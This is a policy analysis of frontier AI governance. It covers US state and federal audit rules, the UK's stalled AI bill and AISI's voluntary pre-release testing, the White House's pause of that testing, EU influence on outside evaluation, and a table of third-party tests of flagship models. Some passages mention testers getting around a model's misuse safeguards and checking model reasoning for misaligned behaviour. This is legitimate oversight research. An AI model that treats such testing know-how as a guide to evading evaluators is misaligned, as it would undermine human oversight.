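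The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the government should check developers' compliance at first, because an independent private market for this work does not yet exist. Under ARI's broader plan, a developer that met the federal standard would automatically satisfy any equal or weaker state duty. If Congress chose that approach, Larkfield's private compliance audit could become redundant, though the lab's records and secure room would still be useful to government assessors.

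### What labs have said and done

Labs have been clearer about which federal law they want than about how they are preparing for one. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework includes third-party audits, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these and several other requirements rely on methods that do not yet exist. If that is right, a company that spends heavily on one audit method today may have to start again.

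An earlier proposal from Anthropic would have required developers to keep copies of their safety frameworks, including updates, for at least five years and to confirm before each release that they had implemented the frameworks. A company that already did both would have much of the evidence a compliance auditor needs. Anthropic has since circulated a draft bill.

Developers were also documenting their safety policies well before Congress took up audits in 2026. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies by December 2025, including Microsoft, Amazon and several smaller developers. These policies remain useful whichever law prevails. But the first version of the report dates from August 2024, so at least some of the policies were written too early to be a response to the FRONTIER Act.

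The most relevant action is the six companies' promise to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. But they made that promise to the president, so it doesn't show how they would have behaved under pressure from only Congress and the states.

### Wait, or hire an auditor now?

Larkfield may have reason to wait, as the coal plants in Dorsey's study did while a court might still free them from a pollution rule. Congress could cancel Larkfield's Illinois duty at any time before 2028. Lawmakers also tend to drop audit requirements, as California and New York both did. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events through June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Congress might follow that pattern by overriding the states and requiring only disclosure.

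The opposing argument is that Larkfield would probably be exchanging one audit for another, whereas the coal plants were hoping for no rule. Illinois enacted its audit in July 2026, after the period CSIS covers. The June draft, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI outline all include outside checks. Even the Senate negotiators were arguing about who should run the tests. Republicans who want to override state laws now need Democratic votes, and Democrats are unlikely to give up the Illinois audit without getting something in return.

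This second argument is more convincing for compliance audits, because the Illinois and federal versions are so similar that most of the work would carry over. Waiting makes more sense for filing systems built around one state's forms and for IVOs, which don't exist yet and which only one of the published bills would require.

A company can still wait too long. If Larkfield needs nine months to find an auditor, negotiate access and run a trial audit, it should start by April 2027 to be ready for Illinois's law. The new Congress will then be only three months old and may well not have decided whether to override state laws. If Larkfield waits for that decision, it will probably be looking for an auditor at the same time as other developers.

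Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the Joint Commitment, may provide the best evidence of how developers respond to this uncertainty. If they hire compliance auditors in early 2027, while Congress could still override the state laws, that will suggest they expect to need auditors whichever law prevails. If they wait until Congress acts or the Illinois deadline is close, the uncertainty is probably delaying them.

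## The UK's delayed frontier AI bill and testing without a statute

In 2024 a new British government promised a law on frontier AI. It then postponed the bill repeatedly, and by December 2026 its business secretary was arguing against such a law. AISI kept testing frontier models throughout.

### How the bill receded

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models." The King's Speech two weeks after the election said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation." According to press reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the technology department wanted the bill to make companies' existing voluntary commitments legally binding. It also wanted to turn AISI into an arm's-length body, with more independence from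 ministers.

Ministers had hoped to publish the bill before Christmas 2024. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that it would not appear before the summer. Its Labour sources said ministers wanted to stay in line with the new Trump administration and feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Officially, the government was still refining its proposals and would hold a consultation. In June 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, dropped the narrow bill in favor of a "comprehensive" one in the next session of Parliament. That bill would also cover copyright, which tied the testing duty to a bitter dispute between AI companies and the creative industries. The next session opened in May 2026, and the government's list of planned bills did not include an AI bill.

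Ministers sounded more open to legislation that autumn. A government spokesperson said that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient," according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) wrote that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

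On 19 October the government proposed an amendment to a different bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly, as one under which ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run tests and penalize those that refuse. A developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Even on this broad reading, the clause is about cybersecurity, and companies can't know what it would require of them until the secondary legislation exists.

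The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee then asked for much more. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The report identified ten gaps, including the lack of any statutory power to access models, and suggested that developers might need a legal duty to prevent harm.

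Less than three weeks later, on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that testing before release should not become a legal duty. He argued that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it regulated (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also said that it is "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

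### How AISI gets models without a legal right to them

AISI's access to models began with a political agreement. At the Bletchley Park summit on 2 November 2023, a group of governments and leading AI companies agreed that governments should help test the next generation of models before and after release. The agreement wasn't legally binding and didn't specify how early a company should hand over a model or in what form.

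Within six months, Politico reported that AISI had been unable to test some models before release. Computer Weekly reported that the Commons science committee was concerned and wanted the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models. The committee's chair made that demand in a statement carried by Wired-Gov. Naming companies would have put some pressure on them without a new statute.

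At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their models before deployment and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate," for example by independent evaluators or their "home governments." The commitments define a home government as that of the country where a company has its headquarters, which is the United States for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. AISI could still take part, but the commitments gave it no special claim to test American models. The companies also promised to explain "how, if at all," they involve outsiders, so a company could keep that promise by saying that it involves none.

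AISI also works with companies under individual agreements. The government signed non-binding memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Also in February 2025, it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the ministerial statement on the change, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the institute focuses on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and does not decide what counts as bias.

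A company that cooperates fully can give AISI extensive access. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had given AISI's testers access to unreleased prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse, versions of its models that don't refuse harmful requests, and the reasoning of the models that watch for misuse. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI's pre-release tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI also measures models' capabilities, and Constantin reports that two OpenAI tools broke its hardest hacking test in five hours.

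However, AISI can't make any company submit a model. The Commons committee adds that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that a company will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and the company disagree about whether a model is safe.

### The interruption of September 2026

On 9 September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1, to AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

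The likely reason emerged two weeks later, on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed this the next day. The White House wanted to ensure American systems were secure before foreign partners received the models. An American official said the request applied to the two developers "because they're American companies" and called it standing policy for every new frontier model. Such a policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier record of testing models before release, unless the US had previously finished its own reviews early enough for AISI to do so.

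By then both companies had launched more models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September, and reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

The White House dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. But Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 at least 15 days before the first report, so the interruption probably lasted more than a month for Anthropic's models.

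### What a statute would change

Suppose Larkfield gives Heron to AISI on 26 November, two weeks before the release. On 8 December, AISI finds a way around Heron's safeguards against biological misuse. AISI can tell Larkfield, but Larkfield can still release the model on 10 December. If the testing agreement requires confidentiality, AISI may not be able to tell the public what it found.

A law could change this in four ways:

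- **Access.** AISI could demand Heron, including a version without safeguards, even if Larkfield would rather not share it.
- **Timing.** If the law required 30 days for testing, Larkfield would have to hand Heron over by 10 November or postpone the release.
- **Information.** AISI could ask for Larkfield's own test results and its records of security incidents, and penalize false answers.
- **Publication.** AISI could publish its findings, apart from details that would help an attacker, whatever the testing agreement said.

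None of these powers would let AISI block Heron, and the Commons committee lists the lack of a power to stop a release as a separate gap. But if AISI could publish a finding on 9 December, Larkfield would be under much more pressure than it would be from a private warning.

The law would also need to define which models it covers, which is difficult for a country that imports them. The committee acknowledges that most of the developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Its chair, Liam Byrne, points out that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. But a duty triggered by sale in Britain would not have given AISI Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" at launch. A British law also couldn't make a company break an American export ban. Such a law would be most useful if the White House merely asked a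 company to withhold a model that was about to go on sale in Britain, because the company would then have a legal reason to refuse.

### Whether compulsion would spoil the tests

Officials fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if the UK creates a regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin relays. In the bargaining models described earlier, a government gets companies to act voluntarily by threatening to legislate. Reynolds worries about the reverse threat, that companies would respond to legislation by withholding their models.

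The threat is plausible because Britain is a small market. If 4 percent of Larkfield's revenue came from Britain, delaying Heron there for a month would cost at most about $7 million, while delaying it worldwide could cost up to $167 million. Under a 30-day testing rule, Larkfield might therefore launch everywhere else on 10 December and in Britain a month later. AISI would test the model before its British launch, but users in other countries would already have it. British companies would also have to wait for a tool they might need to defend their networks.

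But this is a reason to expect delays rather than a permanent loss of access. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction, but Britain had no frontier AI law, so its 7 percent must have had other causes, perhaps including data protection rules. Developers still released most of their models in the EU, which has binding rules and much larger fines. However, the EU is a far bigger market, so companies might tolerate less regulation in Britain.

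A law could also make the tests themselves worse. It can make Larkfield hand over a model, but it can't easily make Larkfield's engineers take the time to explain why a safeguard failed. If AISI could fine companies, or pass evidence to a regulator that could, Larkfield's lawyers would probably want to approve every message to the testers. OpenAI might have been less willing to show AISI unfinished safeguards if any flaw in them could have led to a penalty.

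This objection applies mostly to giving AISI the job of punishing companies. Parliament could give AISI a right of access and leave penalties to a separate body, with limits on what the two may share. British air accident investigators work roughly this way. They have the legal power to demand evidence, but they don't assign blame, and the law restricts other uses of what witnesses tell them. AI companies would have to trust such limits, and they have less experience of them than airlines do.

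The September interruption weakens the case for relying on goodwill. AISI lost access even though, as far as the reports show, it had not become a regulator or antagonized anyone. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted. They want it to depend less on early access by supporting British evaluation firms and researching subjects such as how to verify the actions of AI agents. They do not propose legislation as the remedy.

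### Testing while the bill receded

The table sets the prospects of a British testing duty beside AISI's access.

| Period | Prospect of a British duty | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Low: the Conservative government says it will not rush to regulate | Companies agree to government testing at Bletchley |
| Spring 2024 | Uncertain: an election is approaching | AISI reportedly cannot get some models before release |
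| Late 2024 | Highest: ministers plan a narrow bill | AISI and its American counterpart publish tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 |
| 2025 | Falling: ministers postpone the bill twice | Developers name AISI as a tester of Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 |
| May to August 2026 | Low: no bill in the King's Speech | No reported refusal by Anthropic |
| September to October 2026 | Rising somewhat: ministers propose powers over AI in a cybersecurity bill | Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1; the White House asks for a pause, then relents |

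If the expected British bill had been the main reason for giving AISI access, developers would likely have become less cooperative during 2025, but there is no public sign that they did. The original promise at Bletchley is also hard to explain as preparation for a British law, since the government then in office had said it was in no hurry to pass one.

The bill may still have helped AISI start testing. The first detailed public reports came in late 2024, when a legal duty in Britain looked most likely, and, as with the American agreements, testing was probably easier to continue than to start. The chance of a law also never fell to zero. Until Reynolds spoke in December 2026, a developer could reasonably have thought that refusing AISI would revive the bill.

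Laws elsewhere complicate the comparison, as they did for the revoked American order. President Biden signed that order two days before the Bletchley summit opened, and EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval on the day the Seoul commitments appeared. A test by AISI, like one by CAISI, might also count as outside evaluation under the EU's Code of Practice, which would give Larkfield a reason under EU rules to have AISI test Heron.

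The British record is therefore good evidence that developers did not keep working with AISI mainly because they expected this bill. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of expected law in general. It does suggest that developers pay close attention to their home government. Two years of British plans for a law did not visibly increase or reduce access, but a White House request was apparently enough to interrupt it, even though no statute required the companies to comply.

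## Whether EU expectations change testing outside Europe

The EU can set conditions only for models that reach people in Europe, but a developer may find it easier to follow the same rules everywhere. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) gave this effect its name and argues that the EU can set worldwide standards without treaties or threats, because few companies can afford to give up European customers. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), a shorter version of the article, gives the example of the soft plastic toys that disappeared from McDonald's children's meals in the United States.

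### When companies follow a European rule everywhere

Bradford sets five conditions:

- **A large market.** Companies would lose too much by leaving.
- **Regulatory capacity.** The regulator has the expertise to write rules and the power to punish violations, for example by shutting a company out of the market.
- **Strict rules.** A company that meets the strictest standard usually meets the laxer ones too.
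- **Inelastic targets.** The rule covers something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. Capital can move, so rules on finance spread less well.
- **Non-divisibility.** Keeping separate standards for separate markets is impossible, illegal or too expensive.

Without non-divisibility, EU rules affect only what foreign companies sell in Europe. An American lab that tests a model because it sells the model in Germany is just obeying European law. The Brussels effect begins when the lab also provides the tested model to people outside Europe, such as users in Ohio.

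Bradford calls this change in companies' conduct the de facto effect. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* illustrates it with the many websites around the world that ask every visitor for consent to cookies, as EU privacy rules require. The de jure effect, a change in other countries' laws, often follows the de facto effect because a company that already pays to comply with a European rule may ask its own government to impose the rule on domestic rivals that don't export.

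Bradford built on the "California effect", which the political scientist David Vogel described in 1995. California's large market and strict environmental rules sometimes raised standards across the United States, because manufacturers preferred to make one product for all the states. Bradford added regulatory capacity and inelastic targets to the explanation. She also pointed out that companies may follow the strict rule elsewhere even if no other legislature adopts it. Earlier scholars had concentrated on cases where another legislature did adopt the rule.

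### The conditions applied to outside tests

Europe is probably a large enough market. If a fifth of Larkfield's revenue came from Europe, leaving would cost it $400 million a year, a hundred times the $4 million that preparing for outside tests cost in the earlier example. But whether the market is large enough depends on how much each company sells there. Bradford notes that an EU directive on scrapping old cars changed Korean and Japanese manufacturers but hardly affected American ones, which sold almost no cars in Europe.

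The EU also has the legal powers that Bradford's theory calls for, including the power to restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its capacity to use them is more doubtful. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism within Europe that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and had too few resources.

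The EU AI Act binds any provider in the world whose models reach users in the EU, so Larkfield can't avoid it by moving its laboratory. Nagrath (2026) objects to this reach in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, where she says it burdens American companies and could weaken their lead over China.

Strictness is harder to judge, because Europe asks for more outside testing of models than any American state, though only in a voluntary code, while Illinois asks for more outside checking of companies. As METR (2026) reads the Code, signatories should bring in outside evaluators for each new frontier model and at least every six months afterward for their most capable ones. Bradford anticipated that when jurisdictions are strict in different respects, companies that can't separate their markets may end up doing more than any single regulator required. By 2028, Larkfield could have outside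 testers because of Europe and an outside auditor because of Illinois.

### What a developer can keep to Europe

Whether external testing spreads beyond Europe depends mostly on whether developers can treat the European market separately. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, argues that the Code could have a worldwide effect because it applies to models, and training a separate model for each jurisdiction would cost too much. Test results are even harder to limit to one market. If evaluators find in October that Heron can help make a pathogen, Larkfield learns this about the model it sells in every country.

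Developers can, however, easily set different release dates for different regions, as in the British example. If Larkfield found its evaluators late and needed another month for the European tests, delaying Heron only in Europe would cost up to $33 million, a fifth of the cost of a worldwide delay. Americans would probably use the model for a month before the evaluators finished. If Larkfield started early enough to finish the tests before the planned launch, it would gain nothing by splitting the release. The Code therefore results in tested models outside Europe mainly when developers plan ahead.

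Developers sometimes split their releases by region. In figures from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the share of releases delayed or withheld was four percentage points higher in the EU than in Britain. If Britain is a fair comparison, rules particular to the EU explain at most that difference, and the AI Act is only one of those rules. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal Llama models (which handle images as well as text) from the EU, but its dispute with regulators was about using Europeans' personal data for training. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, notes that some American firms also responded to older laws by redesigning only their European services.

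A developer can also share its results only with European regulators. Signatories report to the AI Office, and CSET criticizes the Code for requiring public summaries only in limited circumstances. California's law may make some of this work public, because a large developer must disclose the extent to which outsiders took part in assessing each new model. But California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation, which the Code covers. If Larkfield's California framework doesn't mention manipulation, the company could probably send the results of an outside manipulation test to the AI Office without disclosing anything about the test in California.

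### The forecast of 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to the AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), when the Act was still a proposal with no specific rules for general-purpose models. They expected parts of it to change companies' conduct abroad, especially at large American firms selling "high-risk" systems. They thought this was also likely for some general-purpose models, depending partly on whether the final Act covered them and whether compliance required "early forking", a fundamental change early in development, such as in a model's initial training.

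The final Act does cover these models, but outside evaluation doesn't require early forking, because Larkfield can hire testers when Heron is nearly finished. Siegmann and Anderljung expected weak effects from duties that a company could meet with a surface-level change for European customers, such as a notice at the start of a chat. An outside test falls between early forking and a surface-level change. Larkfield can postpone the test until the European launch, but once it is done, applying the findings everywhere may cost little.

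Some duties, such as watermarking, are harder to limit to Europe. Anthropic announced that future Claude models would put a hidden watermark in their text to comply with the Act, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). If Anthropic builds the watermark into the models themselves, users outside Europe will probably get it too.

### Safety frameworks that borrow from the Code

The clearest sign of a de facto effect is in developers' safety frameworks. One version of xAI's framework, dated 30 December 2025, two days before California's law took effect, cites that law and discusses two categories of risk (xAI, 2025). The next version, dated 30 June 2026, about a month before the Commission's enforcement powers began, covers the Code's four categories, which xAI acknowledges in footnotes it took from the Code (xAI, 2026). It also adopts the Code's idea of deciding whether each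 "systemic risk" is acceptable, and does not limit any of this to models sold in Europe.

xAI left out the evaluators. The new framework mentions red-teaming by human experts, but does not commit the company to having independent outsiders test its models. The duty to involve them is in the same chapter of the Code that xAI signed and drew on. xAI may still hire them, since its Grok 4.20 model card mentions outside testers, but the framework is evidence that European vocabulary has spread more easily than European testing.

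Anthropic's documents show a similar pattern. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) presented the company's new Frontier Compliance Framework as a response to California. In a July 2026 overview, Anthropic wrote that the framework also serves "other regulatory requirements" and covers harmful manipulation. California doesn't require companies to cover manipulation, and Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy sets no thresholds for it, so European rules are the most likely reason the framework includes it. But the outside evaluators named in the overview are CAISI, METR and the UK's AISI, all of which were testing models before the Code existed.

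In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as both the framework that California requires and the public summary of the one it prepared under the European Code.

California can penalize a large developer for breaking its own framework. If Larkfield promised outside manipulation tests in a single document for California and the EU, California's attorney general might be able to enforce a promise Larkfield made only to satisfy Brussels. Bradford's theory doesn't cover this possibility. Larkfield's lawyers could avoid it by marking which parts apply only in Europe.

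The Code also influences organizations that advise and grade developers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, draws mainly on the Code. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) uses the Code's measures to compare eight developers, including Meta, which refused to sign it, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. A developer that wants a good grade has some reason to follow the Code even where the AI Act doesn't apply.

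Broader surveys provide less evidence about testing. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) describes a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies, only 13 percent of which had a formal AI governance framework. Of the companies with a framework, only 53 percent cited the Act, and 47 percent of those citing it had their headquarters outside the EU. That is about 96 companies, or 3 percent of the sample, and roughly a quarter of them are in other European countries such as Britain and Switzerland. Many of the 96 presumably sell in Europe and have to comply anyway, and citing the Act in a disclosure doesn't show that a company has had outsiders test its AI.

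### Other countries' laws

The evidence for a de jure effect is weaker. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the EU was much less likely to influence US federal law than state law, and singled out California because it had already adopted privacy rules similar to Europe's. This looks partly right, since a legislative analysis of SB 53 lists the AI Act among the bill's influences. But California regulates "catastrophic" rather than "systemic" risk, and its computing threshold is ten times higher than the EU's. Where the state laws let a developer comply with another law instead, that law must be federal, not European.

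New York and Illinois borrowed much more from California than from the EU, so American frontier legislation so far looks more like a California effect than a Brussels effect. Illinois added a yearly compliance audit, which has no equivalent in the Code. This counts against Siegmann and Anderljung's expectation that the United States was unlikely to regulate more strictly than the EU, at least on this point.

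They described another route, in which state laws lead American companies to lobby for a federal one. Developers have lobbied for a federal law, but the state laws they want it to replace are largely American in origin. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators and an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of this was already law in the EU, which Amodei did not mention. Anthropic had proposed third-party testing in 2024, before the Code existed, so its experience in Europe may not be why it supports such a law. An American law would also do little to put Anthropic and its main rivals on equal terms, since most of them also sell in Europe.

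Other countries have borrowed selectively from the EU. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets duties by risk, as the EU's does, but uses the American computing threshold of 10²⁶ for safety duties. The Korean law requires developers of models above that threshold to assess and reduce risks, but not to hire outside evaluators. Japan's 2025 law relies on voluntary cooperation and sets no fines. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found few imitators and named Canada and Brazil as the major economies moving closest to the European model, though Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* cites Chile as a country emulating the Act. None of these cases shows another country adopting the Code's clause on outside evaluators.

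### Opposition in Washington and simplification in Brussels

The Trump administration opposes international AI regulation, and the president has called existential risk from AI a "hoax", according to Uuk's October newsletter. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, promised to keep seeking an agreement anyway. The EU has backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November, Brussels was looking to a global deal after the American elections.

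Foreign governments seem to have more power to stop the Brussels effect in frontier AI than Bradford suggested. She argued that they can do little about it and called them "passive spectators". But the White House interrupted Britain's testing simply by asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models, and it could make the same request about European evaluators. If the companies agreed, they could still launch in America on time, but in Europe they would have to delay their launches or sell models without the outside tests they had promised.

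The EU's simplification of the AI Act has mattered less so far. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the Digital Omnibus as an attempt to make the Act easier to apply and reduce its overlap with other rules. *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (Shankar, 2026) concludes that the amendments changed the timetable but left the substance largely intact, and that the dates for general-purpose models did not change.

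The Omnibus could still make the Code less attractive, because it states that codes grant no "presumption of conformity". With that presumption, regulators would assume that a company following the Code was obeying the Act, and in 2025 CSET counted it as a strong incentive to sign. Signatories can still expect easier dealings with the AI Office, but a developer that dislikes the evaluator clause now has less reason to accept it, in Europe or elsewhere.

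## Whether outside testing rose before the law required it

Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed much more about outside testing in 2026 than in early 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had used outside testers since 2023, and on several measures they changed little or cut back. xAI says that outsiders test its models but has not named them. This is mixed evidence for the prediction that testing rises as legal duties approach.

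### What would count as a rise

Five things matter about an outside test of a model:

- who carried it out
- whether they had the model before its release
- how long they had it
- how deep their access went, such as whether they could use a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests
- whether they could publish what they found

The number of reports doesn't show how much outside testing each model received. Suppose a developer released two models in 2025 and had three outside teams test each one, then released six models in 2026 and had one team test each. If every test led to one report, there would be six reports in each year, even though each model in 2026 got a third as many tests.

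Anyone can also test a model after its release and publish the results without the developer's help, so a large number of third-party reports doesn't show that developers invited outside testing. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined evaluations of social impacts such as bias and privacy in 248 third-party sources and 186 of developers' own release reports.

Disclosure laws can make outside testing appear to increase even if it hasn't. If Larkfield used the same biosecurity firm in 2025 and 2026 but mentioned it only after California's disclosure duty took effect, the public record would wrongly suggest that its use of outside testing had grown.

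Many reports also omit details needed for comparison. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, or the kind of access they had. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most third-party evaluations have not included access to a developer's live internal systems. Even a detailed report on a model may therefore tell readers little about how the company uses it internally.

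### A sample of flagship models

The table below is only a sample. Most of the 2025 rows rely on Future of Life Institute (2025), which combined system cards with a company survey. Most of the early 2026 rows rely on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI listed its testers for o3 in an earlier Future of Life Institute survey. The later rows draw on system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic and on the dated list in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

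"CAISI" includes its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. The lists of testers may be incomplete, and a dash means only that the sample doesn't include that detail.

| Model | Release | Outside testers named | Access and longest time disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | METR's staff | Early version |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | METR, Apollo | After the text version's release |
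| o1 | December 2024 | CAISI, AISI, METR, Apollo | Before release |
| o3 | April 2025 | CAISI, AISI, METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs | Early and final versions |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | CAISI, AISI, METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs, SecureBio, FAR.AI, Gray Swan, Microsoft | Version without refusals; 2–3 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | CAISI, AISI, Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio | Version without refusals; 2–3 weeks |
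| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | AISI, METR, Apollo | "Railfree" version, raw reasoning |
| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | METR | Before release |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 2024 | CAISI, AISI | Before release |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | CAISI, AISI | Before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI, Apollo | Early versions; AISI's came a week before release |
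| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | AISI | Unreleased versions, full reasoning |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | — |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | — |
| **Google DeepMind** | | | |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Early 2024 | Unnamed groups | Safety filters on |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spring 2025 | Unnamed groups | Safety filters off; 3–5 weeks |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | AISI, Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | — |
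| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Early 2026 | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Safety filters off; 2–3 weeks |
| **Meta** | | | |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | No outside test mentioned | — |
| Muse Spark | Spring 2026 | Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI, Handshake AI, Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design | Version without refusals |
| **xAI** | | | |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Unnamed groups | Version without refusals; over 5 weeks |
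| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | None specified | — |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | Unnamed groups | Early version |

Meta changed the most. It mentioned no outside tests of Llama 4, but later named eight organizations that helped evaluate Muse Spark. But some of the eight helped Meta design its own biosecurity tests and interpret the results. Meta also owns a large stake in Scale AI, which tested how well Muse Spark resists harmful requests.

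Google DeepMind began naming its testers with Gemini 3 Pro. However, the longest continuous access it gave any tester fell, from between three and five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro to between two and three weeks for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

OpenAI named nine organizations that tested GPT-5 and five that tested GPT-5.5. It also gave GPT-5.5 to individual cybersecurity testers. The drop may not mean much, since one of the nine was Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI. Pattern Labs, which tested GPT-5, has since renamed itself Irregular, so a comparison of names would wrongly count it as a new tester. The longest access period OpenAI gave was the same for both models, and outsiders finished testing each model only after OpenAI's staff were already using it widely.

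OpenAI's publishing terms also stayed restrictive. Evaluators can freely publish tests of a released model, but need approval to publish what they learned before its release. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. In return for confidentiality, METR got the model's raw reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk at the company.

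The number of outside testers Anthropic used has not grown since 2024 in the sample. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index said the company had a "minimal external footprint." Anthropic did give AISI the full reasoning of an unreleased version of Opus 4.7, which made it easier to look for misaligned behavior.

xAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had Grok 4 for more than five weeks, longer than any other period in the table. If that is accurate, xAI gave testers the most time while telling the public the least about them.

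### What the published scores measure

The Future of Life Institute's index is the closest thing to a regular score for outside testing, though it has no separate grade for this. In the 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Only three indicators involve outsiders: pre-deployment testing, independent review of the company's own evaluations, and bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws).

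Anthropic's overall grade was C+ in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. From December 2025 to July 2026, OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, while Meta rose from D to D+ and Google DeepMind stayed at C. These grades also reflect matters such as military use and whistleblowing, so OpenAI's lower grade doesn't show that its outside testing got worse. The 2026 edition ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, partly because of its range of outside testers.

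The indicator for independent review is more useful here. In evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, the index found no mention of such a review for any of the nine companies' flagship models. The companies were letting outsiders test models, but there was no public sign of outsiders checking the companies' own evaluations. Anthropic's safety framework already promised third-party audits, but one of the index's reviewers noted that the company had "no independent audit."

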